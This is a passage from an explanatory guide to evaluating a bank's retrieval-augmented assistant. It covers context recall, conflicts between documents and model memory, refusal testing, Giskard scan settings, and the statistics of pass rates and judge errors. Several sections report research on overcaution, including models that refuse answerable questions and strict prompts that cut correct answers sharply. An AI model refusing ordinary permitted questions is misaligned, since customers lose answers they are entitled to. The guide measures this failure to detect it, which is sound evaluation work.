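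Here "supported claims" are the claims counted in the numerator of context recall. A judge can check each claim separately, as *RAGChecker* (2024) does.

In the coffee-shop example, the correct answer about returns makes two main claims, that Aurora takes back unopened bags and that the limit is 30 days from delivery. The chunk supports only the first, so context recall is 1/2. The assistant's replies include that claim, so context use is 1/1. By these measures, the failure was in the retriever rather than the model.

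The scores also show where an improvement would help most. Suppose the bank scans its system with 100 questions whose answers each contain one claim. The retriever finds the right passage for 70 of them (a context recall of 0.7), and the model uses it in 63 of those (a context use of 0.9). A perfect model would raise the number of answers drawn from the documents from 63 to 70, while a perfect retriever would raise it to about 90, so the bank should work on the retriever first.

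Neither score counts false additions, such as the 60 days in the coffee-shop replies. To count those, the bank also needs the precision of the answer, which *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025) defines as the share of the reply's claims that the correct answer supports. Context use can't be calculated when the context supports none of the correct answer. It can also overstate how much the model used the context, because the model may have already known a claim that appears in both the passage and the reply.

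### Did the model have enough to answer?

Context recall requires a correct answer to compare with, which a team may not have. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a check that needs only the question and the context. A context is sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient.

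The researchers labelled 115 difficult question-and-context pairs by hand and asked language models to do the same. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. Searching the context for the correct answer agreed with them 81% of the time.

They then looked at how several models answered when the context was sufficient and when it was not:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: wrong |
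|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 14% | 10% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 3% | 10% | 37% |
| Gemma 27B | 71% | 25% | 10% | 35% |

The models declined to answer in the remaining cases. Most models made more mistakes when the context was insufficient, but good retrieval alone would not have prevented all the errors. The exact figures matter less than the method, because these models are now old and each percentage comes from a few dozen questions.

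A scanner with access to the prompts could use this check to sort failures automatically. Engineers would look at the documents, chunks and retriever when the context was insufficient, and at the model and instructions when it was sufficient but the answer was still wrong. This sorting would sometimes be wrong, either because the rater made a mistake or because the documents did. An outdated policy that gives customers 60 days counts as "sufficient" because the definition doesn't require the passage to be true. The model would have followed the document correctly, and the fault would be in the knowledge base. Joren and colleagues found similar cases, along with some in which the model had all the facts but failed to combine them. In a substantial number of cases, they couldn't easily tell where the error came from.

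A bank that looked only at wrong answers would also miss many retrieval failures, because a model can answer correctly even when the retriever fails. On larger public question sets, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, and others relied on facts it had learned in training.

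### When the passage and the model's memory disagree

The bank's model seems to have relied on what it learned in training, instead of what the document states, when it gave the 60-day answer. Researchers have measured how often this happens by giving models passages that conflict with their own answers.

#### Results from 2024

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records, first without a document and then with one. It also altered the fact in each document, from slightly wrong to absurd. It measured how often a model kept its own wrong answer when the document was right (*prior bias*) and how often it replaced its own right answer with the document's wrong one (*context bias*).

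When only the document was right, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 90% of the time, its own answer 4% of the time, and some other answer the rest of the time. When only its own answer was right, it still followed the document 61% of the time, while Claude Opus did so 31% of the time.

One question was about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg according to the reference. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20. It answered 30 when the document gave 30, and 45 when the document gave that false figure, but it went back to 20 when the document gave 300. In general, the further a figure was from the model's answer without a document, the less likely the model was to adopt it. The bank's engineers should therefore test with "90 days" rather than "9,000 days", which a model might reject even if it normally follows the documents.

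*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2024) reports a very different result for passages that contradict basic science, such as one stating that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a passage. When given a false passage and told to use only the context, it chose the answer the passage supported just 47.5% of the time. The bank's dispute window isn't common knowledge in the same way, so *ClashEval* is probably the closer comparison.

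*FaithEval* also tests what happens when the documents contradict each other, as they might if the bank forgot to delete an old policy. When prompted to look for conflicts, the GPT-4 models detected about 89% of them, while the small Phi-3 models detected about 6%. But the extra instruction also lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on ordinary passages with no conflict from 90% to 85%. Fixing one cause can therefore create new failures elsewhere, so it is worth rerunning the whole scan after changing the prompt. Developers still use the benchmark. *Thomson* (2026), for example, includes its tests of conflicting and incomplete documents in an evaluation of a legal model.

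#### Results from 2026

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, tested more recent models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each time, the model saw a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table shows how often the models accepted the false answer. The last two columns come from a separate test on 100 of the questions.

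| Model | Sentence and question only | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

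When given only one short passage, most of these models almost always followed it. If the bank's model behaves the same way, an answer of "60 days" probably means that the model didn't see the right passage, or saw it under unusual conditions. The engineers should check retrieval before attributing the error to the model's training.

For most of the models, the instruction made the largest difference. All five followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly ignored the same sentences, but Llama still followed them about half the time and DeepSeek about 71% of the time. This supports treating a bad instruction as a separate cause. A prompt that invites the model to use its general knowledge, like the one in the coffee shop, may lead it to overlook a good passage.

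Models are also less likely to accept a false statement when its subject is well known. After GPT-5.5 had given its own answer, it accepted a false sentence about an obscure subject 94.6% of the time, but only 71.0% of the time for a well-known one. The bank's rules are obscure, so the model should be more likely to follow the documents. However, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least likely to change their answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that this predicts their behaviour better than how well known the fact is. Fees and deadlines do change, so the model may be less likely to follow documents about them. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by how often people had edited the subject's entry in the Wikidata database, but that study used facts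 about films, which rarely change.

None of this shows how often a real RAG system ignores its documents. The false sentences were short and artificial, and a prompt with ten long chunks is a harder test than a prompt with one sentence. A program scored the replies by matching words. Jeripity Venkata also cites evidence that results from artificial conflicts don't reliably carry over to real systems.

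Models score lower after committing to an answer, which matters for scans with several turns. Suppose the retriever misses the disputes document on the customer's first message, and the assistant says "60 days". The customer asks again, the retriever finds the document, and the assistant repeats its earlier answer. The prompt for the second reply contains "120 days", so the failure looks like ignored context, but it began with a retrieval failure on the first message. To see this, engineers need the prompts from every turn.

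## Can a scan tell a justified refusal from an unhelpful one?

A scan can tell a justified refusal from an unhelpful one if it includes both questions that the documents answer and questions that they don't, and if its judge fails any refusal to answer the first kind. Giskard's quality scan includes both kinds, but its judge may still pass a needless refusal, because the rule for direct questions checks for contradictions and "I don't know" doesn't contradict anything.

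### Two error rates

There are four possible outcomes:

| | The assistant answers | The assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The documents contain the answer | Good, if the answer is correct | Over-refusal |
| The documents don't contain the answer | Missed refusal | Justified refusal |

Each row has its own error rate:

Over-refusal rate = answerable questions refused / all answerable questions

Missed-refusal rate = unanswerable questions answered / all unanswerable questions

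Suppose the bank tests three assistants with 100 questions of each kind, and that every answer to an answerable question is correct:

| Assistant | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions refused | Right outcomes out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Usually gets it right | 10 | 80 | 170 |

On the unanswerable questions alone, the assistant that refuses everything gets a perfect score and beats the useful one by 20 points. The combined score corrects this, but gives the first two assistants the same total even though they have opposite faults. A report should therefore give both error rates.

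How much each rate matters depends on what customers ask. If 950 of 1,000 customer questions are answerable, the third assistant will needlessly refuse about 95 and invent answers to about 10. A needless refusal may only mean the customer has to make a phone call, while an invented dispute deadline could cost them a refund, so the bank might reasonably accept the 95 needless refusals to prevent more of the invented answers.

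### Making a question with no answer

To test questions about absent topics, Giskard's scanner has a language model propose a plausible topic, such as a bank's student overdraft, and checks that the documents don't cover it. A refusal, an "I don't know" or a clarifying question passes. According to Giskard, a reply fails only if it confirms that the overdraft exists or gives facts about it. So "We don't offer a student overdraft" would probably pass, although the documents support it no better than an invented rate, because the bank may well offer one that nobody has added to the knowledge base.

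Checking that a topic is absent from a knowledge base is easy with five short documents but hard with 10,000, which won't fit in one prompt. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do it, used in a test generator called UAEval4RAG. The generator extracts key phrases from the knowledge base, collects recent news articles about them, and has a language model write questions and answers from the articles. It then searches the knowledge base for chunks related to each question and keeps the question only if none of those chunks contains an answer.

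This check can fail if the search misses the relevant document or if the answer is spread over two chunks. Suppose one of the bank's documents states that student overdrafts have the standard interest rate, and another gives the standard rate as 9%. Neither chunk alone gives the rate for student overdrafts, so the generator labels a question about it unanswerable. If the assistant combines the two and correctly replies "9%", the scanner wrongly reports the answer as invented.

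The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the generator and the assistant use similar retrievers, both may miss the same document. The assistant then says it doesn't know the rate, and the scanner records an over-refusal as a justified refusal. A person can catch many of these mistakes by checking both the passes and the failures, searching the documents for a keyword like "overdraft".

It also helps if a different model checks the questions. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, had several language models write test questions and check one another's. On one of their two test sets, models approved 91% of their own questions on average, but only 82% of those written by other models. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception and judged its own questions more strictly. The researchers kept a question only if every model approved it, but an expert who read 180 from each set still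 rejected about 7% of one sample and 12% of the other. Models were especially poor at writing questions about missing information.

Other generators rely on a single model. *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to both write and verify 3,048 questions. Giskard also uses one model for everything by default.

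### Does Giskard's quality scan catch over-refusals?

Giskard's documentation is inconsistent about whether the scan catches refusals. The reference for the scan's main functions says the quality scan catches "refusals to answer", invented answers and omissions. But the direct questions use a contradiction check, which, according to Giskard's *Checks*, fails a reply "only when the answer directly conflicts" with the documents and tolerates omissions. The reply "I'm afraid I have no information about dispute deadlines" omits the 120 days but doesn't conflict with them, so it should pass.

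The other question families don't clearly detect unhelpful refusals. An assistant that refuses to answer hasn't agreed with a false premise, and refusing is the right response when the topic is absent from the knowledge base. The judge might fail a refusal in the two families that test memory and changes of subject, since the assistant could seem to have lost track of the conversation. But those families don't run in single-turn mode, and Giskard lists no family specifically for over-refusal.

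The documentation doesn't show whether a scan can tell the two apart, because verdicts depend on the exact prompt the scanner gives its judge, and the documentation only summarises what the check should do. Either the prompt or the judge could be stricter than the summary suggests. Until someone tests this, it is safest to assume that the scan can miss over-refusals.

The bank's engineers can run that test with little effort by replacing the assistant with a function that always returns "I'm sorry, I don't have that information" and running the quality scan on it. If the function passes the direct questions, the scan isn't detecting over-refusal, and a high pass rate for the real assistant could partly reflect needless refusals. It would help to try a few wordings, because a judge might treat "I can't help with that" differently from "We have no policy on that", which contradicts the documents.

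If the scan misses over-refusals, the engineers can add their own rule. One of Giskard's example rules passes a reply only if it answers the customer's question and states the relevant information. This rule would catch the needless refusal about disputes, but it suits only answerable questions, since it would fail every justified refusal. A rule that checks whether a reply's claims are supported wouldn't help, because a bare refusal makes no claims for the judge to check.

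Other tools can have a similar gap. Under a judge prompt in AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* documentation, the judge decides whether a reply follows the user's explicit instructions, and must answer "Yes" if the reply is purely evasive. The judge is also meant to ignore overall quality and correctness, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But a team that looked only at this score could give full marks to an assistant that never answers.

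#### Questions that test for over-refusal

Direct questions are a good start, but an assistant that refuses too much may still answer the easy ones. Pairs of similar questions are a harder test. The bank's documents give the cost of replacing a lost debit card but not a lost credit card, so a scanner could send a question about each. The assistant should answer the first and refuse the second, so it gets one wrong if it refuses both or answers both.

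Another useful test is a question that resembles a forbidden one. The bank gives no investment advice, but a customer may ask, "If I change the standing order to my investment account at 3pm today, does it take effect today?" According to the documents, it does on a business day, because the change comes before 4pm. An assistant that refuses because the question contains the word "investment" is applying the policy too broadly.

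### Some kinds of question are much harder to refuse

A question about a topic the documents don't cover is only one kind of request that an assistant shouldn't simply answer. Peng and colleagues test six kinds, each with its own criteria for an acceptable reply. If a request lacks details, for example, the assistant may refuse, ask for more information or give a balanced reply that covers several possibilities.

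The experiment used a RAG system built on the Wikipedia articles for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tried three language models in it. The table shows the share of acceptable replies. The bank questions are illustrations.

| Kind of request | Example for the bank | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the documents | "What is the interest rate on your student overdraft?" | 81% | 95% | 77% |
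| False premise | "When did you make replacement cards free?" | 81% | 94% | 74% |
| Harmful | "How do I dispute a payment that I really did make?" | 58% | 76% | 54% |
| Nonsensical | "How many euros is Saturday?" | 46% | 79% | 51% |
| Wrong medium | "Send me a photo of the new card" | 32% | 88% | 16% |
| Missing details | "How much will it cost?" | 17% | 30% | 34% |

Giskard's quality scan covers only the first two rows, which are also the easiest for GPT-4o and Claude. An assistant could handle student overdrafts and false claims about card fees well but still guess what a customer means by "How much will it cost?" The survey of Warsaw students showed that customers send vague messages, so the bank should test these too.

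The models are old, and the percentages depend on imperfect language-model judges. Three of the researchers labelled 150 replies, and the judges agreed with them on 81% to 84% of the verdicts about acceptability. Judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 17% and 81%, but they could explain small differences between models.

#### Telling the assistant to refuse more often

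The simplest way to reduce invented answers is to tell the assistant to refuse when it isn't sure. Peng and colleagues tried three prompts with increasingly strict instructions. They used TriviaQA and MuSiQue, a harder set whose questions require facts from several passages:

| Questions and prompt | Answerable: answered | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, default | 99.2% | 88.0% | 53.2% |
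| TriviaQA, stricter | 98.0% | 88.4% | 84.3% |
| TriviaQA, strictest | 80.0% | 74.8% | 83.0% |
| MuSiQue, default | 79.6% | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| MuSiQue, stricter | 59.0% | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| MuSiQue, strictest | 25.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% |

On TriviaQA, the middle prompt improved refusals with almost no downside. On MuSiQue, it reduced correct answers by 5 percentage points, but it also seems to have prevented many wrong ones, since the share of questions answered incorrectly fell from about 31% to 15%. That could be a good tradeoff for the bank.

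The strictest prompt did more harm than good on both sets. On MuSiQue, it raised acceptable replies to unanswerable questions by only 2 points over the middle prompt, while correct answers fell from 44% to 16%. Peng and colleagues describe the downside of stricter prompts as "a slight decline", which fits the middle prompt but not the strictest one. A team that tested only unanswerable questions on MuSiQue would have chosen the strictest prompt.

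The researchers combine the two results in a joint score:

Joint score = 0.7 × correct answers + 0.3 × acceptable replies to unanswerable questions

For MuSiQue, this weighting gives about 53% for the default prompt, 57% for the middle one and 38% for the strictest. An assistant that refuses everything can score at most 30%. The researchers say each team should choose its own weights, and a bank that worries more about invented deadlines might raise the second weight. With equal weights, the middle prompt would still score highest, at about 65%, compared with 55% for the default and 52% for the strictest.

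### Small changes to answerable questions

Muhamed and colleagues start with a question and passage that a model can handle, then alter one of them to create a problem. Their catalogue has 176 alterations of six kinds: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions or predictions. Each alteration has one of three strengths, and the weakest should not cause a refusal.

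The bank's disputes document could have a contradiction at each level:

| Strength | Change to the document | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It adds that the window was 90 days until last year | Answer "120 days" |
| Medium | It gives both 120 and 90 days as the current window | Refuse and point out the conflict |
| High | It states that the window is 120 days and that no window exists | Refuse and point out the conflict |

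The low level tests for over-refusal. A cautious assistant may notice two numbers and refuse to answer, even though the document makes clear which one is current. The medium level also covers something that Giskard's five families don't target, because those families rely on the documents being a consistent source of truth.

The researchers made 1,600 tests with a single passage and 1,506 with several documents, and ran them on more than 30 models. They told each model to either answer or return a code for the reason it refused. A refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal score with single passages, 73.0%, but scored 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%. The scores would have been higher if the researchers had checked only whether the model refused. The expert's rejections also suggest that some tests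 had the wrong expected response.

GPT-4o's results show why both error rates matter. With single passages, it answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Yet in Peng and colleagues' tests, the same model often answered when it should have refused or asked for details. The questions were different, and the list of refusal codes may have encouraged GPT-4o to refuse. A refusal rate describes a model with a particular prompt on particular questions, so the bank can't assume that a benchmark's rate will hold for its own assistant.

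The 60% is also not an estimate for ordinary questions. The researchers started with questions that all their leading models answered correctly, and every "answerable" question in the test had a deliberate complication. Customers' questions are usually less tricky, though the retriever may add confusing passages.

Another way to control refusals is to ask the model how confident it is and have it refuse when its confidence is below some threshold. Muhamed and colleagues found that models reported maximum confidence in more than 73% of cases, while their accuracy was between 40% and 69%. No threshold can separate good answers from bad ones among the replies with maximum confidence.

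### Where people disagree about the right reply

Some messages contain one question that the documents answer and another that they don't. A customer might ask, "What does a new debit card cost, and what's the interest rate on a student overdraft?" If the documents give the card's price as 12 euros but don't include the overdraft rate, the best reply gives the price and states that the system doesn't have the rate. Because this reply is both an answer and a refusal, a judge should assess each part separately. One verdict for the whole message would hide an over-refusal or an invented rate.

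Partial answers are harder to classify when there is only one question. Suppose the assistant replies, "You can dispute a card payment, but I don't have the exact deadline." Under the same AWS prompt, the judge should assess any partial answer in a reply. This reply would pass the contradiction rule because everything in it fits the documents. But the customer asked for the deadline, and the knowledge base contains it, so the bank should count the reply as an over-refusal.

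Policy refusals need a different rule because the assistant should decline even if it could give a good answer. If a bank's customer asks which fund to buy, "I don't have that information" avoids giving advice but leaves the customer to ask again. The assistant should instead explain that the bank doesn't give investment advice and suggest an independent adviser. One of Giskard's example rules says that the assistant must not recommend a product and must direct the customer to a qualified adviser. Giskard includes questions about unauthorised advice in its vulnerability scan, so the bank needs both scans to see whether its assistant applies the policy too loosely or too broadly.

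A judge can mistake the reason for a refusal. Peng and colleagues point out that a Disney chatbot would probably refuse to explain how to commit a financial crime because its documents don't cover the subject. That refusal reveals little about whether the chatbot recognises harmful requests. A bank should test its assistant with harmful requests close to its own documents, such as how to falsely dispute a genuine payment, so that the retriever finds relevant text and the assistant has to decline because the request is harmful.

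People may reasonably prefer different replies to an ambiguous question. "How much does a transfer cost?" has two answers in the bank's documents, depending on where the money goes. The assistant could ask about the destination or give both prices. Peng and colleagues accept either approach when details are missing, whereas Muhamed and colleagues expect a refusal when an ambiguity prevents a definite answer. For the bank, giving both prices is probably best because the answer is short and saves the customer a message. If there were twenty possible prices, asking would make more sense.

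Even people who wrote the definitions disagree on how to apply them. When three members of Peng and colleagues' team sorted replies into answers, refusals and requests for clarification, their agreement rate was 0.76. The rate was higher, at 0.83, when they judged whether a reply was acceptable, although they had described that judgement as more subjective. Some of the difference may come from having three labels instead of two.

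The bank can reduce these disagreements by deciding which replies are acceptable before it runs the scan. Giskard's library lets a scenario pass if a reply meets any one of several rules. In its example, a customer disputes a card payment. The assistant may open the dispute or ask for the details it still needs, but it may not close the case.

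## How much does a pass rate from one scan show?

The pass rate from a scan is an estimate of the assistant's true pass rate, which is the share of scenarios it would pass if the scanner kept writing new ones of the same kind forever. A small scan gives a very rough estimate. If the bank's assistant passes 8 of 10 scenarios, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%.

### The range around a pass rate

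The range of 49% to 94% is a 95% Wilson interval. If the bank ran many such scans and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a pass rate *p* from *n* scenarios, the two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The same pass rate means more when it comes from a larger scan:

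| Result | Pass rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which works poorly for small samples. For 8 passes in 10 it gives 55% to 105%, and for 10 in 10 it gives exactly 100%, with no margin of error. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated results and found that, with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. If the bank starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely, the Bayesian interval for 8 in 10 is 48% to 94%, nearly the same as the Wilson interval.

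### When every reply passes

A scan with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the assistant fails a share *f* of all questions, the chance that it passes *n* in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an assistant passes every question in a scan, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 26% for 10 questions, 4.9% for 60 and 1% for 300. An assistant that gets one question in five wrong would still pass all ten questions about 11% of the time. One failure among 300 questions raises the bound to about 1.6%.

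These calculations assume that the scanner draws its questions independently, that they come from the population the bank cares about, and that the judge is always right. The second assumption usually fails because generated questions differ from customers' questions, so the interval applies only to the kind of questions the scanner generates.

If the judge misses some failures, the bank can adjust the bound for a clean scan by dividing it by the judge's sensitivity. With 60 passes and a sensitivity of 80%, the bound rises from 4.9% to 6.1%.

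### Related questions

Questions about the same document tend to pass or fail together. If the retriever can't find the bank's document on transfers, the assistant will probably fail every question about transfers.

Suppose a larger bank has 1,000 documents, and its scan uses 60 questions about only five of them, twelve for each. In the extreme case, the assistant answers all twelve questions about a document correctly or all twelve incorrectly, so the scan gives five independent results instead of 60. If everything passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 45%, not 4.9%. Most scans fall between this case and full independence. Giskard's scenarios can also overlap because each one draws on a seed document and up to four neighbours.

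*evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing evaluation results, cites a finding that the standard error can more than triple once it accounts for repeated answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

The usual remedy is to resample whole groups of related questions. For the larger bank, a program would draw documents at random with replacement, keep each document's questions together and recalculate the pass rate. It would repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results would form the interval. But this can't make up for having only a few documents. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for related questions also gave unreliable intervals in small samples. It is better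 to spread the questions over as many documents as possible from the start.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

The judge flags some good replies and misses some bad ones, so the share it flags is usually different from the true failure rate. If the bank has measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct for this:

True failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

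Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges.

Suppose the judge flags 200 of 1,000 replies, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The corrected failure rate is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or 14.3%, which is about 143 replies. The judge correctly flags about 114 of these and wrongly flags about 86 good replies, so only 57% of its flags are real failures.

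The correction can give impossible results. If the same judge flagged only 6% of replies, the formula would give a failure rate of −5.7%. We would expect the judge to wrongly flag about 10% of good replies, so either the 6% rate was low by chance or the bank has underestimated the judge's specificity.

#### How precise is the corrected rate?

The bank estimates the judge's error rates from a sample of labelled replies, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval that accounts for this uncertainty. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 100 replies, and the bank measured the judge's accuracy on 50 wrong replies and 50 acceptable ones. Their formula then puts the corrected failure rate between 0% and 30%. If the bank knew the judge's error rates exactly, the range would still be about 3% to 25%.

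Measuring the judge required a person to label 100 replies. If that person had instead labelled the 100 replies from the scan and found 14 wrong, the bank would have had a narrower interval, about 9% to 22%, without needing the judge.

Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be before using it and measuring its errors beats using people alone. If the judge can mark an unlimited number of replies and its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% when half of the replies are wrong, and above about 93% when a tenth are. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

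An automatic judge is still useful for finding failures for people to read. The labels are also more useful if the bank can reuse the judge's measured error rates in later scans. Lee and colleagues show that this works even when the assistant's failure rate changes, as long as the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before.

#### When the judge treats two systems differently

The judge's error rates may change when the bank changes its language model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example of how badly this can distort a comparison. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, was:

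| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 4.8 | |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its interval still clearly favoured the wrong model. The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to 1.38 for Qwen but only 1.09 for Gemma. A total of 1 would mean that its verdicts were unrelated to whether an answer was right. The correction divides by the total minus 1, so a total close to 1 magnifies any error.

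PPI++ starts from human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Suppose a person labels 100 randomly chosen replies out of 1,000 and finds 14 wrong. The judge flagged 22 of those 100, but only 20% of all 1,000, so the labelled sample was probably slightly worse than average. PPI++ therefore lowers the estimate by part of the difference:

14% + 0.5 × (20% − 22%) = 13%

The weight of 0.5 is roughly right for a judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A worse judge gets a smaller weight, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ greatly between models. The bank should label some replies from both versions of its assistant by hand before it compares the versions.

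Before launch, the bank sometimes only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit such as 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test for this that uses the judge's verdicts on a large set of replies. The test adjusts the passing threshold for the judge's errors and for the uncertainty in estimating those errors from a small labelled set.

### Settings that change the result

#### The scenario budget

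A bank can limit the total number of scenarios in a Giskard scan. The scanner divides this total among the families of questions by a multinomial draw, which works like rolling a die once for each scenario. In an example from the documentation of NumPy, a Python library, 20 rolls produced one number seven times and two others once each.

A family that draws no scenarios goes untested. Giskard doesn't state the weights, but if its five quality families are equally likely, the chance that at least one gets nothing is:

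| Budget | Chance that at least one family goes untested |
|---|---|
| 5 | 96% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 20 | 6% |
| 30 | 0.6% |

The printed results of the guide's demonstration include only two of the four scenarios. The other two may have belonged to the families that single-turn mode skips.

The mix of scenarios drawn for a scan can also change the overall pass rate. Suppose the assistant passes 95% of direct questions and 50% of false-premise questions. If a scan has eight direct questions and two with false premises, the expected pass rate is 86%. If it has two direct questions and eight with false premises, the expected pass rate is 59%. A report should therefore give the number of scenarios and the pass rate for each family.

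If the bank sets no budget, each family gets five scenarios by default, so a normal multi-turn scan covers all five families. But even if all five scenarios in a family pass, the upper bound on that family's failure rate is still 45%.

Other settings can raise the pass rate by removing tests. For example, the vulnerability scan can exclude attack datasets whose licences don't allow commercial use. Giskard's *Customize a Scan* warns that the same assistant will then score better.

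#### Empty reports

A scan can look clean because it tested nothing, for example when a quality scan has no knowledge base. This can also happen when Giskard runs garak: if an engineer leaves the prefix "probes." off a test's name, the scanner skips the test and returns a clean result.

Automated pipelines make this mistake easier to miss. The example script in Giskard's *Run the Scan in CI* replays saved scenarios whenever an engineer proposes a change and stops the build if any fail. If the saved file contains no scenarios, the build passes. The bank's script should also check that every expected family ran and that enough scenarios finished without errors.

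#### The seed

A seed is a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Giskard uses 42 by default. The seed fixes choices such as how the scanner divides the budget, but the language model can still word its questions differently each time, which can change what the retriever returns.

Reusing a seed can also repeat a gap in coverage. If the draw assigns no scenarios to the absent-topic family, another scan with the same seed, budget and families should leave it out again. The bank would need to change the seed or raise the budget to test that family.

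### Running the same questions again

The assistant may answer the same question differently on another run, and the judge may change its verdict on the same answer. *evalci* points out that one model's score can vary between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

Suppose the bank replays 60 scenarios. The assistant always passes 50 of them and has an even chance of passing each of the other ten. Two runs will differ by four or more failures about 12% of the time, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The bank could see a pass rate of 95% one day and 88% the next.

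Running each scenario several times shows which results are unstable. If the assistant gives the right dispute window in four runs out of five, a customer who asks has about a one-in-five chance of getting a wrong answer. With a single run, the tester would probably see only the right answer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends collecting repeated answers to reduce random variation in the score.

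But if the assistant passes ten questions 30 times each, the bank can't claim the 1% bound that applies to 300 independent questions. The 300 good replies give it a precise result for those ten questions but little information about others.

### Comparing two versions

Each new scan uses different questions, so the pass rate can change even if the assistant hasn't. To compare two versions of the assistant, the bank should save one set of scenarios, called a suite, and run it on both. Engineers call this a regression test because it can show that something that used to work no longer does.

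Giskard's *Save and Version a Scan Suite* explains that the saved file contains the scenarios and their rules, but not the assistant, the judge or the knowledge base. If the bank switches judges between runs, it should save the old replies and have the new judge mark them too.

A replay of the quality scan may not send exactly the same questions each time, although Giskard describes replays that way, because a language model plays the customer. If the model writes its messages during the run, the file fixes its instructions but not its exact words. The bank can check by comparing the conversations from two replays. Giskard's *Write a Custom Scenario Generator* shows how to save literal questions instead, which are better for a regression test.

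#### Counting the scenarios that changed

With the same questions in both runs, the bank can compare the results one scenario at a time. Suppose the old version fails 12 of 60 scenarios and the new one fails 7. There are several ways this could happen, including these two:

| | Fixed | Newly broken | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the versions are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
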